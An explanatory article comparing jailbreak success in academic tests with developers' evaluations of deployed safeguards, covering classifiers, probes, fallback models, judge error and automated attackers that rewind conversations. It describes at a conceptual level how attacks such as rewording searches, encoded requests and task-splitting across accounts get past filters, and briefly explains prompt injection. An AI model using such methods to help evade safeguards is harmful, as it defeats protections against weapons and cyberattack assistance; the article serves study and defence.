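# Circumvention of deployed language model safeguards: in-use bypasses compared with tested robustness

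## Safeguards on deployed language models and what counts as a bypass

Publicly available large language models can answer questions on almost any subject, including questions whose answers could help someone break into a computer network or grow a pathogen. The companies that run these models therefore use safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a released model from giving harmful help. Safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests and closing users' accounts. A jailbreak, or bypass, is a way of using the model that gets past its safeguards. Developers look for jailbreaks before release, largely through red-teaming, in which authorised testers try to defeat the safeguards to find their weaknesses.

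The results of that testing can be hard to reconcile with what happens after release. On June 9, 2026, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (a government testing body) and outside organisations had spent thousands of hours red-teaming Fable 5 and a restricted version of it, and that none had found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unblocks most or all of a class of harmful tasks. Later that month, *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a post on the computer security blog Schneier on Security, reported that the restriction against cyberattacks had lasted only days.

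Both statements can be true because they may describe different kinds of events. A deployed model is part of a system with several safeguards, and a person can defeat one while the rest hold.

### The path of one request

Suppose a user pastes a program's source code into a chat and asks the model to find its security flaws. The request is dual use, meaning it can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. The program's owner needs the answer to fix the flaws, but an intruder could use it to break in.

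The first safeguard is the model's own training. Developers show the model many examples of requests it should decline, including deliberately tricky ones, until it refuses similar requests by itself. The model can take the whole conversation into account, but it usually cannot check who is asking or whether a user who claims to own the program really does. It can also fail on wording unlike anything in its training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, letting through about one in twelve, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Automated attackers had written those prompts to defeat older models, so the figures do not describe ordinary traffic.

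That test left out the next layer, the classifiers. A classifier is a smaller automated system that scans requests or outputs and blocks those it scores as harmful. It runs separately from the main model, so a user who talks the model out of a refusal has not switched it off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) sets out how the stages fit together:

- A fast topical classifier scans the messages in every conversation for content related to biology and chemistry or to cybersecurity.
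- Anything it flags goes to a "safety reasoner", a model trained to place the response in a list of threat types and block it if the risk is high.
- For higher-risk uses, another classifier tracks the main model's activations, the internal values it computes while producing an answer. A suspicious pattern pauses the reply until a separate check has decided whether the content is harmful.

The code review would trigger the topical classifier. The safety reasoner would then have to distinguish a routine review from the large-scale automated search for flaws that OpenAI reserves for vetted users. A classifier can get this wrong by accident or because a user worded the request to mislead it. It is also weak against projects split into small steps. OpenAI warns that a user can combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products into something harmful.

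When a classifier fires, the system may block the answer. Fable 5 instead passes the request to a less capable model and tells the user. Anthropic reported in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback, and that the substitute was Claude Opus 4.8. Fallback relies on the classifier to detect misuse, so it does nothing about misuse the classifier misses. Unlike blocking, it still gives a decent answer to a defender whom the classifier stops by mistake, while limiting an attacker to what the weaker model can do.

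Some users need the stronger model's help with exactly these tasks, so developers keep separate access tiers for them. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic first offered it only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Their September successors, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, also share identical weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). OpenAI reports that when Astra was asked to write a demonstration that a software flaw is exploitable, it completed 2.4% of cases under standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, the company's setting for verified defenders. Vetting gives developers evidence of who the user is and why they are asking, which the other layers mostly lack. It gives less protection after access is granted, and OpenAI lists stolen accounts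 and work outside the approved scope among the risks within its trusted group.

Other checks happen after the conversation. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, partly to find new jailbreaks and attacks that run across many requests. Such offline monitoring could connect one innocuous code review to forty others, each on a different company's program, but it cannot withhold an answer the user has already received.

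The final step is action against the account. At OpenAI, accounts that pass a risk threshold may go to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. The company may then monitor the account more closely, apply stricter blocking, suggest that the user apply for trusted access, or suspend or ban the account. It may also make the model itself refuse more readily for accounts it considers higher risk, so monitoring results can affect how the model handles later requests. OpenAI acknowledges that account enforcement is "a coarse tool" in a field where defenders' work looks so much like attackers'. A ban also applies only to one account, and the user may have another.

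Anthropic calls this combination of safeguards "defense in depth", meaning that no single mechanism is perfect but together they make misuse difficult. The amount of protection depends on the attacker's goal. For biological weapons, OpenAI is less concerned about a single response getting past one layer, because it hypothesizes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps. In cybersecurity, a single answer could matter more if it disclosed a serious flaw that nobody else had found.

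### Three meanings of "bypass"

When a deployed model has several layers of safeguards, "someone bypassed the safeguards" can mean that a user got the model to continue after a refusal, that an exchange got past a classifier built to block it, or that the user got help that matters to an attacker. A classifier may still cut off the reply after the user gets past a refusal, and a reply that gets past the classifier may be worthless.

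Developers do not use the word "jailbreak" consistently. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses it for any technique that bypasses a model's safeguards, even a minor one. Earlier in June, during a dispute over a public claim to have jailbroken Fable 5, the company's spokesperson used a much stricter definition. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that, under this definition, a true jailbreak must get past the core safeguards and also give meaningful assistance with something like bioweapons development or a sophisticated cyberattack. Coaxing the model past its conversational refusals did not qualify. The stricter definition is sensible for judging how much danger a finding creates, but it is also convenient for a developer, since a demonstration can work exactly as its finder described and still not count.

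Whether an incident counts as a bypass can depend on the definition. Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot about a detective novel from 1934. It has trained the model not to reveal the murderer and added a classifier to block any reply that does. The model refuses when a reader first asks who did it, but names the murderer after the reader rewords the question a few times. Both safeguards have failed, so this is a bypass under a definition that counts failed safeguards. It is not a bypass under a definition based on what the reader gained, because every online summary of the novel gives the ending. If the chatbot had given the same answer a month before the novel was published, it would have been a bypass under both definitions.

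The two cases differ in uplift, or capability gain, which is what a person can do with the model's help beyond what other available tools already allow. Uplift therefore changes as those tools change. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found it then would have given an attacker a great deal of uplift, assuming no other tool could find it, but a model that finds it today gives none because every scanner detects it.

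Developers can also change what their safeguards block. In June 2026, Fable 5's classifiers treated finding vulnerabilities as ambiguous and blocked much of it. Fable 5.1, released that September, permits vulnerability discovery in source code at every access level. A user might have needed a jailbreak to get the code review described above in June, but could have got it with an ordinary request after the September release.

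A task-specific jailbreak unblocks only one task or a few, while a universal jailbreak works across many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each. Developers fear universal jailbreaks most because an attacker could use one at every step of a long project. OpenAI thinks it likely that some exist for any model built on deep learning, and aims to make finding them slow and expensive. Anthropic considers complete prevention probably impossible, and its launch announcement noted that the UK institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in a brief first round of testing. A finding of "no universal jailbreak" therefore applies only to one kind of bypass and to the amount of searching done, and any number of task-specific jailbreaks could still exist.

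### Misses, false positives and the safety margin

Harmful and harmless cybersecurity requests often look the same, which makes it hard for a developer to block only the harmful ones. Anthropic sorts these requests into four classes. Prohibited uses, such as building ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual use includes developing exploits and testing a network by breaking into it, which security professionals do every day with the owner's permission. Low-risk dual use leans towards defence and includes finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. Benign use includes debugging and applying patches. Fable 5's classifiers should block prohibited uses and high-risk dual use, and allow benign use. In low-risk dual use, they block a large fraction of requests that the company does not find very worrying.

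Anthropic deliberately has classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and calls this a safety margin. A harmless request that a safeguard blocks is a false positive. The table gives invented numbers for a classifier that handles 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful.

| Safety margin | Harmful requests missed (of 100) | Harmless requests blocked (of 99,900) | Harmful share of all blocked requests |
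|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 200 | 29% |
| Moderate | 5 | 2,000 | 4.5% |
| Wide | 1 | 8,000 | 1.2% |

Going from no margin to a moderate one catches 15 more harmful requests and blocks 1,800 more harmless ones, or 120 for each extra catch. Going from moderate to wide catches only four more and blocks another 6,000 harmless ones, or 1,500 for each extra catch. Harmful requests are rare in this example, so most of the blocked requests are harmless even with no margin. Whether catching the last four justifies blocking another 6,000 harmless requests depends on what those four users could have done with the answers.

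Real systems show the same trade-off. SecureBio, an outside evaluator, tested OpenAI's models on biology requests it had sorted into ones a model should refuse and ones it should allow. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it allowed 95.3% of the benign requests, compared with 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic went further when it launched Fable 5 and blocked almost all biology queries, because it judged that misuse in that field could be catastrophic.

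A developer can also improve the classifier, which reduces the trade-off rather than just striking a different balance. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes rewriting the rules for what the classifier should block, with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and then retraining it. Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. The company also checked that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, a much less precise result than the 85% figure. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5.

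A classifier that blocks more harmless requests gives people more bypasses to find. A user who gets one of these requests answered has bypassed the classifier without obtaining anything dangerous, which Anthropic calls a minor jailbreak. A cautious developer should expect more such reports than a permissive one, so a raw count of reported bypasses is a poor way to compare two companies' safeguards.

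### Prompt injection and downloadable models

People sometimes also use "jailbreak" for prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material that the model will process, such as a web page or an email. The aim is to turn the model against its user, for example by stealing data or making an unauthorised payment. OpenAI tests for this separately. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts per scenario succeeded against Astra an estimated 8.5% of the time. That rate does not measure how easily a user could get help with a cyberattack. The terms are not quite settled, since OpenAI also speaks of "direct" prompt injection when a user tries to override instructions from OpenAI or a product's developer.

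The other problem concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* names both difficulties in its title. When someone runs a model on a private machine, the original developer can't screen its use with a classifier, monitor traffic or close an account. The only safeguard left is the model's refusal training, which anyone who has the weights can remove with further training. The subject here is the remaining case, in which a user tries to get harmful help from a model that its developer still runs and can protect.

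## Academic jailbreak experiments and how they score success

Many academic jailbreak experiments use open-weight models, which researchers can attack thousands of times without losing access because there is no account for a developer to close. Others test commercial models through the programming interface that businesses use. Both kinds of experiment have much the same design. Researchers collect a set of harmful requests and apply an attack, which is a method of altering each request so that the model may answer it. A judge, usually another language model, then grades the target model's responses. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, that produce a response the judge grades as harmful.

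The reported success rate depends on the model, but also on how many attempts the attack gets, which requests the researchers chose and what the judge counts as a success. Any of these three choices can change the rate by tens of percentage points.

Researchers began to automate jailbreaks in 2023. Some used a model's own weights to search for text that made it comply. Others had a second language model rewrite a request after each refusal. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) recounts that early studies often counted a response as a success if it did not open with a stock refusal phrase. Two benchmarks improved on this in 2024. HarmBench supplied a shared list of harmful behaviours and a judge trained to recognise them. StrongREJECT supplied 313 requests and a judge that scores how useful a response would be to the person asking.

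In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) describe trying to reproduce a reported 43% success rate against OpenAI's GPT-4, obtained by translating requests into Scots Gaelic. They found that the full responses were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

### The number of attempts

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal the first time and an answer the second. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For an attack with a 1% chance per attempt, repetition alone raises the chance of at least one success to 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, over 100 attempts.

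Researchers have compared attacks without allowing for the number of attempts each one gets. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published comparison in which one method scored 89% and another 31%. The lower-scoring method got one response per request, while the higher-scoring one got 392 and needed only one of them to work. An attack that works on 1% of attempts would succeed at least once in 392 attempts 98% of the time.

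They also put 160 requests to Meta's Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, with no jailbreak and a setting that makes the output unusually random. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one response as a success. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored about 88% on the same model with roughly 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the sophisticated attack's apparent benefit may have come from repetition.

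The formula can overestimate or underestimate success because real attempts are not independent. One reason is that requests differ in difficulty. If 100 requests each have a 1% chance of success per attempt, about 63 of them should succeed at least once in 100 attempts each. If one request always works and the other 99 never do, the average chance is still 1%, but only one request will ever succeed. An adaptive attack, which uses its failures to adjust to the particular defence, can be more likely to succeed on its tenth attempt than on its first. Against a deployed system, the chance of success may instead fall with repeated attempts, because the developer can tighten the safeguards on an account after a run of flagged requests.

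Changing the number of responses an attack is allowed per request can reverse a ranking. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models. On one model, automated rewriting with up to 25 responses per request had a 64% success rate, compared with 32% for a fictional-scenario attack with a single response. When each attack was allowed at most five responses, the rewriting attack's rate fell to 16% and the fictional scenario's rose to 66%. The second test also cut the rewriting attack from five starting points to one, so the response limit doesn't account for the whole change.

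### Which requests count as harmful

If a request set includes harmless questions, a model's answers to them are wrongly counted as safeguard failures. In the set of 160 requests, plain questions with no jailbreak were counted as successes between 31% and 52% of the time, depending on the model. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one question asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten questions about political activities, they judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be clearly acceptable in two.

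Souly and colleagues found other defects in the request sets then in use. One request asked whether "these symptoms" meant cancer but listed none. In AdvBench, a popular set of 520 requests, 24 asked for bomb-making instructions, so a single weakness in a model could count 24 times.

StrongREJECT's own requests avoid these faults, but the benchmark deliberately uses questions that a person with internet access could find good answers to within an hour. This makes responses easy to grade and safe to publish. However, a successful jailbreak gives an attacker very little uplift, because the information is already easy to find. A high score shows that the model will help with forbidden requests, but it is almost no evidence of how useful that help would be on a harder request.

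### What the judge accepts

Souly and colleagues compared several automated judges with human graders, who scored 1,361 responses from 0 to 1. The responses came from four models and were produced with 17 jailbreak methods. Matching refusal phrases gave scores 0.48 higher than the human ones on average and tended to rank weaker jailbreaks above stronger ones. The HarmBench judge and StrongREJECT's rubric each scored only about 0.01 too high, while OpenAI's moderation tool scored 0.16 too low.

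Nguyen and colleagues found that phrase matching can inflate success rates. Across their three models, attacks that translate requests into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time by phrase matching, but only 2.7% of the time when a language model applied StrongREJECT's criteria. They read the 50 final responses from one model and found that 31 had merely translated the request back into English. Those 31 counted as successes under phrase matching because they contained no refusal phrase, even though they didn't answer the request.

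Better judges still make mistakes that an average can hide. Mu tested six of them on two sets of human-labelled responses. The best, JADES, splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and checks the response against each. It counted 5.8% of the failed jailbreaks in one set and 3.9% in the other as successes. JailbreakBench, which asks a language model for a single overall verdict, did much worse on the harder set, which contains no outright refusals. The human labellers agreed with only 64.7% of the successes it reported there. One of the two sets came from JADES's developers, so JADES's lead should be treated with some caution.

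Judges can also miss real successes. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, took 596 responses that people had already graded, about 45% of them as harmful. Gao's error counts imply that the HarmBench judge would label about 53% of these responses harmful, while three small general-purpose models prompted to act as judges would label about 36%, 8% and 3% of them harmful. Gao didn't tune the prompts, and larger models would probably do better.

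These small judges were also easy to fool. When Gao added harmless framing around harmful text without changing the text itself, each of them reversed between 57% and 100% of its correct "harmful" verdicts, while the HarmBench judge reversed 3.4%. Jailbroken responses often include disclaimers or fictional framing, so this weakness could affect ordinary scoring even when nobody is trying to fool the judge.

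The effect of judge error follows from a short formula:

measured rate = (real successes recognised × true rate) + (failures wrongly passed × (1 − true rate))

If an attack succeeds 1% of the time, and the judge recognises 90% of successes but wrongly passes 5% of failures, the measured success rate is 0.9% + 4.95%, or about 5.9%. Roughly 85% of the reported successes are then mistakes. Stronger safeguards make real successes rarer, so the judge's mistakes account for a larger share of the measured rate. A judge can also make two equally vulnerable models look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on both models and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet it reports 60% for one and 46% for the other, because it mostly passes failures on the first and mostly misses successes on the second.

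Repeated attempts multiply these mistakes too. If a judge wrongly passes 1% of refusals and scores 100 independent responses to each request, it will credit the attack with success on 63% of the requests even if the model never helps. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 each of 50 unaltered harmful requests 100 times. Phrase matching found at least one success for every request, a trained judge for 80% and the StrongREJECT criteria for 50%. An informal reading by hand found successes for about 42%. Llama 2 had refused all 50 requests when asked once, so a first refusal was weak evidence that it would keep refusing, but phrase matching greatly overstated the danger.

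### Whether the answers are any good

A response can be specific, convincing and wrong. Few graders could tell whether a recipe for a weapon would work, and researchers have good reason not to test one. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They trained or instructed models to decline school mathematics, for example, and then used jailbreaks to get the answers anyway. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

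tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / original accuracy

"The Jailbreak Tax" measures the share of a model's normal accuracy that is lost under a jailbreak. It counts only the cases in which the jailbreak got an answer, so refusals don't affect the result. A model that normally solves 90% of the problems but solves 45% under a jailbreak has a jailbreak tax of 50%.

The drop in accuracy, or tax, varied widely between attacks. Some attacks barely reduced accuracy, while others, mostly those that rewrite the request, reduced accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%. An attack's success rate did not predict its effect on accuracy. With Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, two rewriting attacks got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy on that test fell by as much as 26%. In Meta's Llama 3.1 family, accuracy fell about as much for larger models as for smaller ones.

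That last result no longer seems safe to rely on. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, applied 28 jailbreaks to the company's models on five sets of multiple-choice science questions, most of them about biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. Most of the jailbreaks disguised the request in a code, which the stronger models were better at reading. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of prompting for each answer and kept the best score, as a persistent attacker might, which lowers the measured loss of accuracy.

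The performance loss was larger on questions that needed more reasoning. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training had to take actions in a longer task, not just answer questions, and some of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average. Jailbreaks may therefore still make a model less useful to an attacker with a demanding project. But Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on this loss in a safety case, the structured argument that the risk from a system is acceptably low. That seems right, particularly because the most effective attack they tried reduced the strongest model's performance by only about 2%.

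### Content filters and attacks that adapt to them

Most of these experiments test refusal training alone. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, added the classifiers that a deployed product would have. They combined earlier request sets and removed near-duplicates to get 417 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. They ran ten published attacks and checked whether a range of filters would catch the altered request or the model's response. An attack counted as successful only if it got past the filter at both stages and still produced a harmful answer.

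Without a filter, an attack that searches through many rewordings succeeded 98% of the time against the open-weight model Mistral 7B. OpenAI's moderation tool missed 28% of those cases, and Meta's LlamaGuard missed 8%. At least one filter could detect nearly every attack, and Xin and colleagues concluded that earlier studies may have overestimated how well jailbreaks work in practice.

However, individual filters had large gaps. An attack that disguises requests as programming tasks got past one filter every time, though two others always stopped it. A developer could run several filters together to close such gaps, but each would add its own false positives.

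A bigger reason for caution is that the published attacks target a model's refusals and were not built to beat these particular filters. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) criticises this practice of testing a defence on a fixed collection of jailbreaks that worked against earlier models. A real attacker can see that an attempt has failed and change it. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) designed a separate attack for each of eight defences and broke all eight. Those defences target prompt injection rather than jailbreaks, but the same point about testing applies to both.

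Zhu and colleagues provide a more direct comparison. Their most effective attack searches automatically for inputs that a classifier misses. On 25 harmful biology requests, it got between 92% and 100% of the exchanges past Anthropic's deployed classifier, depending on the model. Most of the other 27 jailbreaks rarely got through. The classifier would have looked nearly secure if Anthropic had tested it only on those.

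### An automated attack on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8

In June 2026, soon after the release of Claude Fable 5, Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence published *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, one of the largest academic tests of current commercial models. The study used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and four families of attack, with an uncensored open-weight model as the attacker. An apparent success counted only if at least two of three judge models confirmed it. The strongest attack, a branching search through rewordings, succeeded on 11.5% of requests against Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.1% against Fable 5.

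Franco's later revision gives 8.5% and 5.0% for the same attack on the same number of requests. The main change was to the judging panel. One of the three original judges had confirmed at least 99% of the responses it was given, so a response effectively needed only one other vote. The revision used five judges and required four to agree. It also added Fable 5.1 and reported how the results would change under other voting rules. The table covers the two attack families that Franco ran in full against all three models, the branching search and one-shot persuasion.

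| Model | One judge is enough | Three must agree | Four must agree | All five must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.45% | 3.53% | 2.72% | 0.82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 10.39% | 8.68% | 5.76% | 1.37% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.91% | 9.35% | 8.19% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 does best under every scoring rule, so that result is fairly reliable. Opus 4.8's rate varies more than sevenfold across the rules, and whether it looks better or worse than Fable 5.1 depends on the rule. Fable 5.1 also faced a newer attacker model than the other two. Franco therefore trusts the direction of the difference between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 more than its size.

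The type of attack mattered more than any of this. Fixed disguises, such as encoding a request or placing it in a standard template, succeeded in 0.17% of nearly 47,000 attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. The branching search succeeded about 50 times as often as the disguises against Opus 4.8 and over 100 times as often against Fable 5. One-shot persuasion, which gets no feedback from the model, succeeded 3.0% of the time against Opus 4.8, 0.4% against Fable 5 and 7.6% against Fable 5.1.

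It is hard to establish whether Anthropic's classifiers were running during these tests. Franco states that the study did not model production safeguards such as output filters and monitoring, and that these would lower the success rates further. But the requests went to the commercial models through a hosted service, so any classifier Anthropic applied on that route would have acted on them. Fable 5 returned an empty response to 44% of attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Other outside testers ran into Fable 5's safeguards at about the same time. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several organisations found the model refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

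The results by subject also suggest that the classifiers were active. On requests to develop exploits, an area Fable 5's classifiers should block, attacks succeeded 21.9% of the time against Opus 4.8 and never against either Fable model. If the service had been passing these requests to Opus 4.8 and returning its answers, some of Opus 4.8's failures should have appeared under Fable 5's name. The classifiers most likely blocked many of the requests outright, though better refusal training could produce the same pattern.

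Franco also found that, among attempts that got a response, the branching search succeeded about equally often on Opus 4.8 (10.1%) and Fable 5 (9.7%), and concludes that most of Fable 5's advantage against this attack came from declining to answer. But an empty response still keeps harmful help from the person seeking it, so the safeguard worked. The two percentages also cover different requests, since each model left different ones unanswered.

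Franco argues that even the best-tested models remain "reliably breakable" under sustained automated pressure. The evidence supports this for the full range of requests, which includes legal advice, copyright infringement and insults as well as malware, but much less for the subjects that developers guard most closely. Across both attack families in the table, cybersecurity requests succeeded 0.28% of the time on Fable 5. All the true rates could be somewhat higher, because the panel reviewed only responses that a faster automated scorer had flagged.

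### From a success rate to an attacker's chances

Academic experiments are best at comparisons that keep the requests, attempts and judge the same. In Franco's study, the gap between fixed disguises and adaptive search is far too large for a modest difference in judge error to explain. Comparisons between papers with different judges and attempt limits usually deserve little weight. A single confirmed success can also be informative, whatever the overall success rate, because it shows developers a weakness they can look for and repair.

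Scoring a response as successful doesn't by itself establish that it would lead to real harm. The judge sees only the text, not whether a person could follow the instructions, had the necessary equipment or could have found the same material elsewhere. The test requests are also short and separate, whereas a serious misuse project might need dozens of correct answers that build on one another.

The success rate also doesn't reflect how many requests an attempt takes, how much they cost, or the risk of losing an account. In Franco's study, a whole branching search counts as one attempt, and the attack that repeatedly rewrites a request could send up to 96 versions of it. Franco abandoned that attack against Fable 5.1 because of the expense. For an ordinary user, losing the account may matter more than the expense. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each failure carries a 5% chance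 that the developer closes the account, the attacker has about a 17% chance of succeeding before losing the account, compared with 63% over 100 attempts without that risk. With six accounts that the developer could not connect to one another, the chance would rise to about 67%.

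## Developers' automated tests of the complete safeguard system

Outside researchers often can't tell which of a commercial model's safeguards are active during a test, as Franco's experiment on Fable 5 showed. Developers know which are active, and they can switch individual safeguards on and off, see what each one blocked and repeat the same attack on their next model. Anthropic and OpenAI both run automated tests like this before releasing a model, although some of the best-known results cover only part of the system.

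### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers in 2025, mainly to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The classifiers are based on a "constitution", a set of written rules for what to allow and what to block. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the group that the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts most tightly. A language model uses the rules to write synthetic examples, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. The company can cover a new kind of misuse by changing the rules and generating more examples, without waiting for real attackers to supply them, but the examples will probably miss anything the rules leave out.

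In the first version, an input classifier checked the request, and an output classifier checked the answer as the model generated it and could stop it partway. In Anthropic's tests, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The classifiers therefore stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

The starting figure of 86% means these attacks were already good at getting past Claude's refusals. The test measured how much protection the classifiers added, not how often an ordinary attempt would succeed. The average also matters less to an attacker than the best attack does, because an attacker who tries 100 techniques and finds four that work can drop the other 96.

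The first version also required 23.7% more computation and raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. Its output classifier checked the model's answer without seeing the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got through. One scattered a harmful request through harmless-looking material, and the other had the model disguise its answer so that it looked innocent without the request.

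Both kinds of attack tended to make the model less capable. Under two such attacks, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%, a jailbreak tax of 56% and 34%. This did little to reassure Cunningham and colleagues, because the wide range suggested that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's capability even less. The smaller losses that Zhu and colleagues later measured on stronger Claude models support that concern.

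### Cheaper checks in the 2026 version

The 2026 version replaces the two checks with an exchange classifier, which reads the request and answer together. Human testers found less than half as many serious weaknesses per query as in the older design, but the new classifier cost about 50% more to run.

To reduce computing costs, Anthropic arranged its classifiers in a cascade. A small classifier checks all traffic and sends anything suspicious to a larger, more accurate one. In one version, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. The small classifier can be oversensitive because its false alarms only trigger a second check. It still has to catch most harmful traffic, since the larger classifier doesn't check anything the first one passes.

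Even a small classifier has to read the whole exchange for itself. A probe avoids this by reusing the activations that the main model has already computed while writing its answer. The calculation is simple:

probability of harm = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b)

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the activations at one point in the text. The weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and the constant b, come from training on labelled exchanges. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. One odd word could raise the total, so during training Anthropic averages the total over consecutive word fragments. This teaches the probe to respond to sustained signs of harm.

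In the finished system, a probe screens all traffic, and the probe and a separate classifier together make the final decision on anything suspicious. The two catch partly different things, and together they add only about 1% to the computation required. Anthropic also argues that a model's activations will be much harder for attackers to manipulate than its words. That is plausible, but the automated search by Zhu and colleagues showed that a well-equipped attacker can still get through Anthropic's defences.

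Anthropic measured the effect on ordinary users through shadow deployment, in which the classifiers mark the exchanges they would have blocked but let them continue. Over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the first version. Anthropic treats the 0.05% as a refusal rate for harmless queries, but some of the flagged exchanges may have been harmful, so the share blocked by mistake could be a little lower. The flag rate does not measure how many harmful exchanges the classifiers missed.

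Fable 5's safeguards look far stricter by comparison, partly because their fallback rate is measured per session, and a session can contain many exchanges. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* repeats Anthropic's figure that fallbacks occur in under 5% of sessions, which could be up to 100 times the earlier rate. If each exchange had an independent 0.05% chance of a flag, a 40-exchange session would have a 2% chance of at least one. Fable 5's classifiers also cover more subjects, including cybersecurity, and Anthropic deliberately gave them a safety margin.

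### An attacker that can rewind

Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards use the same two-stage design. To test them, Anthropic built an automated attacker from a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without safeguards. The attacker tries to get Fable 5 to carry out a short offensive task, such as exploiting a vulnerability or creating ransomware. It can run Fable 5 for up to 400 turns. When the safeguards block the attacker, it can return to an earlier point in the conversation or start again, and try something else.

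Rewinding makes the test much harder for the safeguards to pass. Suppose a task takes ten steps and the safeguards let each step through 30% of the time. An attacker who has to stop at the first block finishes about once in 170,000 attempts. If the attacker can return to the last successful step and try again, they finish in about 33 turns on average, assuming each retry has the same 30% chance. To stop this attacker, the safeguards need to block at least one necessary step almost every time, however the attacker approaches it.

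Anthropic chose tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that failures would reflect the safeguards rather than a lack of skill. The attacker completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, both under default safeguards, but only 5% with Fable 5. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* gives the last two figures as 56.6% and 5.4%, and reports that Fable 5's safeguards blocked every offensive task in tests that made no attempt to evade them.

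The attacker was the same in the drop from 57% to 5%. Part of the drop may reflect a stricter policy rather than sturdier classifiers, because some of the tasks were dual use and Fable 5 deliberately blocks more dual-use work.

The tasks were easy, which also limits what can be concluded from the remaining 5%. An older Claude model could usually do them, so even a successful jailbreak would give an attacker little uplift. In a statement quoted by SC Media, Anthropic acknowledged that the tasks were "mostly simple and not representative of real cyber usage". It added that it had not yet seen a jailbreak succeed on more complex and realistic tasks in its production system. Those tasks matter more, but a failed jailbreak on them is harder to interpret because the model may have been unable to do the work.

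On most interfaces, a Fable 5 customer could complete more than 5% of these tasks, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, and the attacker got that model to complete more than half of them. The test measures how well the safeguards block access to the stronger model's abilities, which is a sensible aim if the weaker model is already on sale.

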